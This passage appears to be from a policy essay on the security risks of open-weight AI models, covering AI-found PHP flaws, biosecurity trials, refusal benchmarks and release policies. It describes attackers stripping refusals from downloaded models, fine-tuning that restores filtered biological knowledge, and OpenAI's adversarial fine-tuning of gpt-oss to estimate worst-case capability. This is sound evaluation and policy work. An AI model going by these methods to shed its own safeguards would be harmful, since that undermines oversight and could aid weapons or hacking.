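On an optimistic reading, October was painful because people are finally fixing flaws that had been in the software for years. AI finds many in a short time, developers fix them, and fewer remain. Lambert expects discoveries to rise steeply before levelling off, though he thinks this will take a long time. Open models can help by making the search cheaper. Semgrep, which sells tools for detecting vulnerabilities, reports in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) that GLM-5.3 matched one of Anthropic's closed models at this task. A small company checking its own code would benefit from the lower price.

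People are discovering more software vulnerabilities. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to attack* (2026) quotes the researcher Jerry Gamblin, who counted 100,000 new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in the first 322 days of 2026, or about 310 a day. The first 100,000 took eighteen and a half years, or about 15 a day. This count is not enough to tell whether flaws are running out, because people are also searching much harder. A better sign would be if the same amount of searching found fewer serious flaws in old code.

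On 23 October, PHP's developers described another flaw that could let attackers run commands, though only in unusual configurations. In November the company Depthfirst used frontier AI to find one more, which it called phpAfterShell. The Blaze knew of no attacks using it by 24 November, and a patch was available. Both flaws involve the way PHP tracks the progress of uploads, so researchers may be clearing the remaining flaws from a neglected part of the code. But these discoveries could also be the start of a longer series. Ross Anderson described how the first published attacks on bank security processors led to many more, because related flaws tend to come in groups.

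Anderson's formula gives a rough idea of how long the difficult period might last. If a program has had *t* hours of effective testing, the chance that another hour of searching finds a flaw is about *K*/*t*. An attacker who makes *a* hours' worth of attempts a year will therefore find about

*a* × *K*/*t*

flaws a year. Suppose that *t* is 100,000 hours and normally grows by 5,000 a year. AI then makes both attackers and defenders ten times as productive. At first attackers find ten times as many flaws as before. That number returns to its old level only when *t* has also grown tenfold, to a million hours. At 50,000 hours a year, this takes 18 years.

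If AI instead makes defenders a hundred times as productive and attackers only ten times, *t* grows by 500,000 hours a year and the same recovery takes less than two years. These numbers are invented, and the calculation rests on Anderson's idealised assumptions, including random searching. AI may find flaws that random testing would almost never reach. Still, the example shows that the optimistic reading requires both a limited stock of flaws and a much larger gain from AI for defenders than for attackers, even though both can use an open model.

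### Can the people who write patches keep up?

PHP's maintainers had known about their problem for two years, so they needed people to fix it, not just more scrutiny of the source code. Tom's Hardware reports that the team consists of one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Mozilla had paid engineers working on its security bugs around the clock, but PHP's position is far more typical of open-source projects.

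Each product that includes PHP also needs its own update, and somebody has to work out which products those are. By 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products for PHP2Shell. It had confirmed that 218 were vulnerable and 144 had a fix, and was still investigating 354.

Users then have to install the updates. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found in early November that about 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable. Wiz, which sells cloud security, saw faster progress. The number of vulnerable machines fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. The organisations Wiz sees are probably more careful than average. Censys may also count some patched servers as vulnerable, because Linux distributors sometimes add a fix without changing the version number.

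Fixes reach users much faster when one company controls every copy of the software. On 17 October somebody reported that eight keys used to certify websites' identities were compromised, and Chrome blocked them within two hours. No company can do the same for the owner of a forgotten web server. Many owners had evidently stopped updating long before October, since 73% of PHP installations were running versions past the end of their normal support.

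A model that finds more flaws isn't much use to these maintainers by itself, whether it is open or closed. It may leave them worse off for a while, because every published repair gives attackers a new clue. AI could also help by writing and testing patches, but the maintainers would still have to check that each patch works with other people's software, the step that had delayed the PHP repair.

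## Does the answer differ for biological weapons?

Openness improves security only if defenders can act on what they learn from it. PHP's developers released a patch the day after details of PHP2Shell leaked, but no laboratory could produce a vaccine that quickly, and some diseases still have no vaccine. The biological risk of releasing a model may therefore be unacceptable even when the hacking risk is acceptable.

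### When publishing helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose a way to judge whether published knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI had at first held back its larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Researchers who published similar models justified doing so with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments hold outside computer security.

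Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and couldn't have got it otherwise. The attackers who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Whether defenders gain depends largely on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

Software does well on both counts. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system in each building. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have been worse still, because that knowledge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against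 one. Research on how to make a virus falls somewhere between these cases. It may lead to a treatment, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI can imitate people, which has little to do with biology. Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, and no software update can stop people from recognising colleagues by their voices. They were also writing about research in general, and they left out benefits other than security, such as medical progress. Their view of software now looks somewhat optimistic, since a hospital pump, like a lock, is harder to fix than a browser.

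### How long each defence takes

The Covid-19 pandemic gives the best recent figures for biology, though the virus was new to everyone and governments spent enormous sums fighting it.

| Defence | Time until it was ready | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | PHP2Shell: 1 day after the details leaked | Owners who don't install it |
| Noticing an outbreak | Covid-19: about 3 weeks after the earliest known patients fell ill | Early cases look like ordinary illness |
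| Vaccine | Covid-19: just under 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence | Human trials, manufacturing and distribution |
| Screening of DNA orders | Already in use | Sellers who don't screen |

Eleven months was very fast for a vaccine. The previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years, and HIV still has no vaccine more than forty years after scientists identified the virus. Distribution then took much longer. A year after Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

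AI might not make vaccine development much faster. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the sequence, and most of the remaining time went on testing and production. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days, but even that would be a long time for a disease to spread unchecked.

Screening, by contrast, can stop an attack before it starts. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This is quick, but its value depends on how many companies do it. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the first serious bipartisan US bill to make screening compulsory. Passing and enforcing such a law takes far longer than writing a software patch, and other countries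 would need their own laws.

### Could data filtering reverse the comparison?

These slow defences seem to make biology the worse case for open models. But data filtering may work better for biology than for hacking, because few customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did no worse on unrelated subjects. The main need may therefore be more careful choices before release for biology, and better defences outside the model for hacking.

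One weakness in this argument is that some dangerous knowledge is also useful to defenders. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, had specialists write 542 questions and sort them into three groups. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* classifies 249 as questions that a model should refuse to answer for anyone, 149 as questions about research that could be misused but that verified scientists may need, and 144 as harmless, though some of these come close to risky subjects.

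The developer of a closed model can answer questions in the middle group for a vaccine researcher and refuse everyone else, while an open developer has to make one choice for all users. Filtering out this material would not affect most customers, but some people who work on defences would lose access to it. Those people could use a closed model instead, if its developer approved them.

Filtering may also fail for models that specialise in biology. Some of these learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design new molecules. Many are open. For example, NTI reports that the University of Washington released the protein design tool RFdiffusion3 as open-source software in December 2025.

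*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, published by Scale Labs, examines models whose developers had filtered the training data. In some cases, fine-tuning rapidly restored the missing knowledge. The researchers also found that, even before fine-tuning, a filtered model's activations may contain useful signals that a very simple statistical method can detect. The harmless sequences left in the training data presumably follow many of the same patterns as the excluded ones.

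This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tested language models, the kind of model a beginner would ask for advice. Specialised design tools are more likely to help someone who already knows a lot of biology. Filtering therefore looks most promising against unskilled attackers using future chatbots.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

All of this matters only if models help people do dangerous work, and until recently most of the evidence came from written tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They gave 77 of them the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

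For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, and nobody gave them instructions beyond safety training. The study mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

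The models did seem to help with some of the work. Of the participants who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

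The trial was too small for its main result to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues suggest that such capable models helped so little because beginners may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. On one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. By the end, people with models rated them as less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without models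 had become more convinced that one would have been useful.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that supplied the models, helped fund the trial. Those companies benefit from a finding that their products add little danger. But the researchers registered their main question in advance, and the people judging the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to. Hong and colleagues also say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

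### Later models and more skilled users

Models have improved since the trial. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the test's release in 2025, reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

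These scores are weaker evidence of danger than they appear. The participants in Hong's trial could use o3, which already outscored most experts on this test, yet few completed the work. An extra eight points may make little difference to a beginner who can't keep cells alive. However, newer models can also carry out long tasks with other software, which this test doesn't measure, and they may be better at noticing their own mistakes. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 was more open about its limits than some earlier models, although it once kept defending a wrong reading of a scientific paper until someone pointed out the error.

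We can infer even less from the trial about trained biologists. Many of its participants were probably below what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, unable to use good advice when they got it. A graduate student with several years in a laboratory could check an answer, ask a better question and follow the advice. SecureBio was more concerned about GPT-5.5 helping experts plan than about it giving novices practical help, after its specialists spent about 22 hours questioning the model. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with experienced people.

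Hong and colleagues also did not test any open models. But the companies had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so the results are a reasonable guide to what an unfiltered open model of similar ability would offer.

### How open models respond to dangerous questions

SecureBio put its 542 questions to 52 open and closed models. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open model refused fewer than half. SecureBio tested the models as released, before anyone had removed their refusals. Nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless questions, so the cautious models didn't get their scores by refusing to discuss biology.

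The closed models also changed while SecureBio was finishing its work. Over three months, Google added filters to its service that raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions by almost 30%, without raising its refusals of harmless ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious over the same period. Closed developers can therefore weaken a safeguard for everyone as easily as they can strengthen it, but open developers give up the ability to make an improvement like Google's for every user after release.

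There is less evidence about what open models can do in biology than about what they refuse. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological tasks and hacking. CAISI devoted a separate chapter to GLM-5.2's hacking ability but not to its biological ability. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), an older assessment of open and closed models, could not rule out that most of them belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, where models need stronger precautions. It said a firmer conclusion would require more detailed work.

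According to Bengio and colleagues, several closed developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. An open developer with an equally ambiguous result can't rely on a filter, because users can run the model without it. The developer has to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, hold the model back or accept the risk.

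SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical protection if a capable, permissive open model is available. A developer could use the same point to justify releasing another open model, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise everyone can justify publishing by pointing to somebody else who was about to publish.

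### Materials, knowledge and a single success

Many people doubt that knowledge is the main obstacle. An attacker also needs equipment, supplies, a place to work and practical skill, none of which he can download. NTI judges that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what people can carry out in a laboratory "remains a significant constraint". Hong's trial gives this view some support, since most participants failed even though they were given equipment and supplies that they would otherwise have had to find themselves.

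Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute part of this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND. They challenge the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill that people supposedly acquire only through practice or from a teacher. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. They warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

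One determined man's success with chemistry may not carry over to biology, and it doesn't show how many others would have failed. But in Hong's trial, more than half of the 76 beginners who had no AI model learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder. Nearly everyone failed the other core tasks. The need for tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a serious barrier at some steps and a weak one at others, and nobody can count on it to stop everyone who tries.

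The reply to the argument about materials is that one successful attack could do irreversible harm. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, greater potential harm makes any advantage to attackers or defenders matter more. Most failed attempts would do little damage, but a pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill people far from the attack, and better vaccines later could not undo those deaths. The earlier break-even calculation, which offsets extra incidents against prevented ones, therefore works poorly here.

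Suppose that 100 people attempt such an attack over several decades, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If models make each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it rises to about 13%. If models also double the number of people who try, it rises to about 24%. The inputs are invented, except for the 1.4, which comes from Hong's uncertain estimate, but they illustrate that a modest amount of help could matter a great deal. The number of people who try could matter just as much, and a trial with paid volunteers can't measure that.

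By the same calculation, if material barriers such as screening DNA orders and controlling other supplies halved each person's chance of success, the 24% would fall to about 13%. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stricter screening of DNA orders as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get, and for open developers to invest in safeguards. Unlike safeguards inside a model, screening also works against people using open models that are already public, or no model at all.

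## Which release policies would give defences time?

Patches, vaccines and DNA screening all take time to put in place. Developers can provide some of that time by choosing when they publish a model's weights and who gets them first, and governments can require them to do so. But holding back weights also makes researchers and small defenders wait. A good release policy would delay attackers long enough to help defenders prepare, while keeping most of the benefits of outside scrutiny.

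### What each side is asking for

The signatories of a letter published on 24 July ask American policymakers not to prohibit open weights and to avoid "premature restrictions" on them. They also want public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and more computing power for startups and researchers. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories when the letter came out. CBS News later put the number at more than 70, and many more joined after that.

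The letter, which Microsoft hosts, welcomes rigorous testing but calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, this would give defenders no time, because the harm would have to happen first. That may be tolerable for scams, which people can study and then counter, but it's a poor rule for pandemics.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the letter's most prominent backer. He wrote on X that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier, and that open ones strengthen safety and cybersecurity. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, a Reuters story, explains that Nvidia benefits because open models create demand for its chips beyond a handful of leading developers. Other signatories are buyers who want lower bills. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*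 reports that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir have argued publicly that open models will help customers control their costs.

In his reply, which Anthropic published three days after the letter, Amodei proposes that the United States keep advanced chips out of China, stop companies from copying American models through large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He sees no security benefit in banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

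Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of shielding its closed models from competition, and that Amodei denied it. Still, the first two measures would slow Anthropic's rivals. Although the third looks neutral, open models would probably fail more often if testers removed a model's refusals first, as they should.

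OpenAI was not among the letter's signatories on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026), but it had signed by the time Amodei replied. Three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company can consistently oppose a ban and still think that a particular release is dangerous. The letter and Amodei's reply are also closer than the public argument suggested. Neither favours a ban, each supports testing, and they seem to differ mainly on whether a government should be able to require the tests before release.

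### Would closed models concentrate power?

The signatories' other main argument is that if a few companies control the most capable models, they have power over everyone else, who depends on their prices, rules and security. A break-in or serious fault at one of them could affect a large part of the economy at once. Hugging Face experienced this dependence on a small scale in July, when closed models refused to help it investigate an attack.

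Open weights reduce this dependence but don't remove it. A hospital can keep using a model it has already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw it. But the hospital can't train the successor, and the developer may keep that one closed. Most of the strongest open models also come from a few Chinese companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report of November 2026, which found that 60% of American requests on the marketplace OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open models, mostly Chinese ones. The concern in the report is that the United States will come to rely on China instead of on a few American companies.

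Elizabeth Seger, a researcher with no model to sell, has questioned whether open release spreads power as its supporters suggest. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), she and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits for some future models, and that developers could achieve many of the same benefits by other means. She also distinguishes letting more people use AI from giving more people a say in how it is governed. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model lets anyone use it, but makes an irreversible decision for everyone without consulting them.

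That is a good objection to letting developers decide whether to open or close a model. The design of the rules also matters, because a rule that kept all capable models closed would give their few owners the power that the signatories fear.

### Staged release and Z.ai's two weeks

In a staged release, a developer gives a restricted group access first and widens it later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. More recently, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

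Besides giving selected security partners early access, Z.ai offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers, Axios reports. An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. (Concordia has worked with Z.ai on its risk framework, so it isn't a detached observer.)

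Z.ai said it had strengthened the model's safeguards by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training carried over to downloaded copies, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of how people modified the weights.

The German site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.3*, gives the release date as 28 August, while the Italian company Noze, in an article of the same name, gives 25 August. Either way, the delay was far too short to repair most of the flaws that Z.ai's teams had found.

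A delay of this kind would be more useful if its length depended on progress in fixing flaws instead of a set date. Z.ai could have promised to publish the weights once the maintainers of widely used software had fixed, say, nine-tenths of the critical flaws the model had found, or after six months at the latest. Without that limit, one slow maintainer could block the release indefinitely, or a developer could use "safety" as an excuse to keep a profitable model to itself.

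Staged release mostly delays scrutiny rather than preventing it. Academic researchers wait some months for access, and small organisations can't use the model for defence during that time. The selected partners can start work at once, so how useful the delay is depends largely on who they are. For example, a group of browser developers and large banks would do little to help a supplier of hospital pumps.

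### What a licence can do

Z.ai also attached a condition to GLM-5.3. Noze describes the licence as almost identical to the MIT licence, a very permissive standard one, except for one clause, which applies to companies that let others run or fine-tune the model as a service and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. These companies must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause doesn't apply to finished products that merely have the model built in.

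A licence may restrain large hosting companies, though it won't stop criminals. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has, so many people have to rent access. A host can filter requests and close accounts, which restores some of the control that Z.ai gave up by publishing the weights.

The problem with Z.ai's clause is that it covers companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, which mostly have security teams and reputations to protect already, but exempts a small host that advertises models without refusals. The clause may also have a commercial purpose, because the largest American cloud companies compete with Z.ai for customers who want to rent its model.

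The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which built the cheap Chrome exploit, is released under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the larger model.

### Testing the model as an attacker would alter it

Since attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, a useful test has to measure what the model can do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be harmful and then measured its capabilities.

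*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes two versions of this test. They trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They also trained it on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. They rewarded the model for success in both versions, rather than only showing it examples.

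OpenAI compared the altered versions of gpt-oss with o3, its closed model, and with the best open models then available. The altered versions did worse in both biology and hacking than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety framework. Compared with the other open models, they may have raised biological ability slightly, but they didn't substantially advance what open models could do, and OpenAI released the original gpt-oss.

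This is probably the best precedent so far for testing an open model. OpenAI had more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its result is a reasonable estimate of what such attackers could have achieved at the time. Outside experts reviewed the method but had no power to stop the release. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

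The estimate also applies only to the training methods available when it was made. According to Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3*, that model completed 105 of 869 exploit tasks under the shorter of two time limits, while GLM-5.2, built on the same base, completed 29. Anyone running a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June would have needed to anticipate that more than threefold rise. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin below the level it considers dangerous, and retest old models as training methods improve. The developer can't withdraw an old model that fails, but can warn defenders.

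Testing doesn't interfere with scrutiny, since a model that passes is released in full. It gives defenders time only if failing has consequences, such as a delayed release or a longer period of restricted access.

### Thresholds for keeping weights closed

One policy would bar developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of danger. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a graduated version in which developers may release a model more openly the more they demonstrate its safety. The report criticises a situation in which one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely releases a similar one.

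CFG gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic thought its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored better on general tests. CFG concedes that those tests don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's unpublished ones, which weakens the example considerably.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the two strongest Chinese open models of summer 2026, show how misleading general ability can be. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3, and the two perform about equally well on ordinary programming, according to Z.ai's figures.

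| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 753 billion |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work on a computer's command line) | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| DeepSWE (programming tasks) | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed, of 869) | 36 | 105 |

A threshold based on size would have restricted the wrong model, and one based on general ability would have treated the models alike. Regulators would have to measure the dangerous ability directly, with tests that developers can't easily prepare for. This is much more work than counting parameters, and the tests will need replacing as models become too capable for them.

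A strict threshold gives defences more time than any other policy here, provided every developer able to reach it complies. It also reduces scrutiny the most, because independent researchers lose access to the weights of the models that most need study. Less scrutiny would be lost if the threshold rose as defences improved. A level of hacking ability that is dangerous while most servers lack a patch may be acceptable two years later. Biology has no comparable patch, so regulators might have to leave that threshold unchanged for a long time.

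### Weights for vetted researchers

Özcan and colleagues suggest that in high-risk fields, developers might give some weights only to verified users with an approved purpose, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases. Researchers would have more freedom and privacy than if they worked on the company's own computers, and the company couldn't easily cut off an unwelcome study halfway through.

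Releasing weights only to approved researchers has failed before. Meta released its first Llama models this way in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. A file that hundreds of people hold is hard to keep secret even when nearly all of them are careful. If 200 recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With ten recipients, the chance is under 10%.

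Developers could therefore give the weights to a few well-secured laboratories and offer everyone else supervised access on the company's machines. That would preserve the most important research on a closed model for as long as the weights stay secret. It wouldn't reproduce the effect of thousands of strangers trying odd ideas, which Linus's law depends on.

### Duties on sites that host models

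Most people get open models from a few websites, so a government could regulate those sites instead of every developer. It could require them to check who is uploading a very capable model, confirm that the developer has tested it, and remove versions altered to cause harm.

Removing a popular model does little because people have already copied it. By 2 September, at most eight days after publication, the two versions of GLM-5.3 had been downloaded more than half a million times in total. Even allowing for repeat downloads, that is too many copies to recover. By then, people had also posted compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware.

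A check before publication could give defences time because no copies would be in circulation yet. If Hugging Face had to receive evidence of worst-case testing before hosting a model as capable as GLM-5.3, a careless developer would lose its most convenient distributor. The developer could still use a site in another country or a file-sharing network that nobody controls.

Taking down models that don't refuse requests would inconvenience casual misusers more than determined ones, and would also affect security researchers who use these models legitimately. A hosting site could instead ask people to identify themselves before downloading such models. This would keep the models available for research and leave a record of who downloaded them in case of misuse.

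### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

All these policies need some way to decide which releases are dangerous enough to restrict. The most influential answer is marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), where they ask anyone claiming that open models are dangerous to work through six points:

1. the particular threat, including who would carry it out and how;
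2. the risk that already exists without open models;
3. the defences that already exist;
4. evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk;
6. the assumptions and uncertainties in the argument.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technology. An experiment might show, for instance, that a chatbot can explain a dangerous subject, but not test whether a search engine does so equally well.

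The US government reasoned similarly. President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open weights. In July 2024 the NTIA reported that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. This advice was sensible for the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

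Applying the six points to GLM-5.3 gives quite a different result than for those models. The specific threat was that criminals would use it to write working exploits. Earlier open models had been much worse at writing them. Browser makers could respond quickly, but hospitals couldn't. The main uncertainty was how many criminals would manage to run the model. A careful user of the framework would have found a real marginal risk in August, so marginal-risk reasoning doesn't always favour release.

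Bengio and colleagues warned that if a policy limits only the risk added by each release, many small increases add up. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises total risk by no more than 5%. If each release adds the full 5%, the risk grows by a factor of 1.05^*n* after *n* releases, which is about 2 after 14 releases and more than 4 after 30. With one release a month, the risk would double in about 14 months even though every release followed the rule.

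Something like this happened over the summer on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. Z.ai reports scores of 77.2% for GLM-5.2, 80.0% for Kimi K3, 83.3% for an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 84.5% for GLM-5.3. No step was larger than 3.3 points, but together they took open models past the closed Claude Fable 5, which scored 83.8%.

Comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date would show the total increase in danger. But it would also penalise a developer whose model only equals three others that are already free, and blocking that model would protect nobody. A regulator might do better to judge each developer by what its own release adds, and track the total separately. When the total passed an agreed level, the regulator would tighten the limit for everyone and pay for stronger defences. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests did part of this by comparing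 the model both with other open models and with o3, which provided a baseline that didn't rise with each new release.

### The law in late 2026

**The European Union** has the most developed rules. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open licence is exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

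The Act sets no waiting period between testing and release, so it doesn't guarantee defenders any time. It lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but while such an order works for a closed model, it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Act's computing-power threshold is also a crude measure of danger. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they could easily fall on the same side of the threshold despite their very different hacking abilities.

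**The United States** relies on voluntary federal review. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that allows the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. In August the administration showed companies a framework for carrying out the order. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that under this framework the government asks only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for testing, and exempts open models from American companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might still review an exempt model later if its abilities increased sharply.

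This is backwards if the aim is to buy time, because the government gets an early look at closed models, whose developers can correct a mistake the next day, but not at open models, whose developers can't. The gap may have mattered little in August, when American open models trailed the closed ones, but it will matter more if Washington succeeds in encouraging stronger open models. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open weights.

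Officials have been more hostile to Chinese models, mainly for economic reasons. They have discussed sanctions over alleged distillation, and Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make companies disclose which Chinese models they use. Neither measure would slow an attacker. After the July attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. A developer cannot build one into weights that run on somebody else's machine, so such a law would have to exempt open models or effectively ban them.

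**China** mainly regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of these services to control content and, in many cases, to undergo a security assessment. The measures contain much less about publishing model weights for others to run, so Z.ai's two-week delay seems to have been voluntary. CFG noted in 2025 that the Chinese government might eventually restrict open release to protect its strategic interests, which would slow the spread of capable open models more than anything the US government is considering.

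### If one country restricts release and others don't

Ion Stoica's objection to restricting American developers has merit and applies to all these policies, because developers elsewhere may keep releasing models. The congressional report that Uren describes found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. It recommends that the United States build up its own open models rather than relying only on obstacles to China's. If American developers withheld a model and a Chinese company released an equally capable one a week later, defenders would have one extra week to prepare, and American researchers would not have the withheld model to study.

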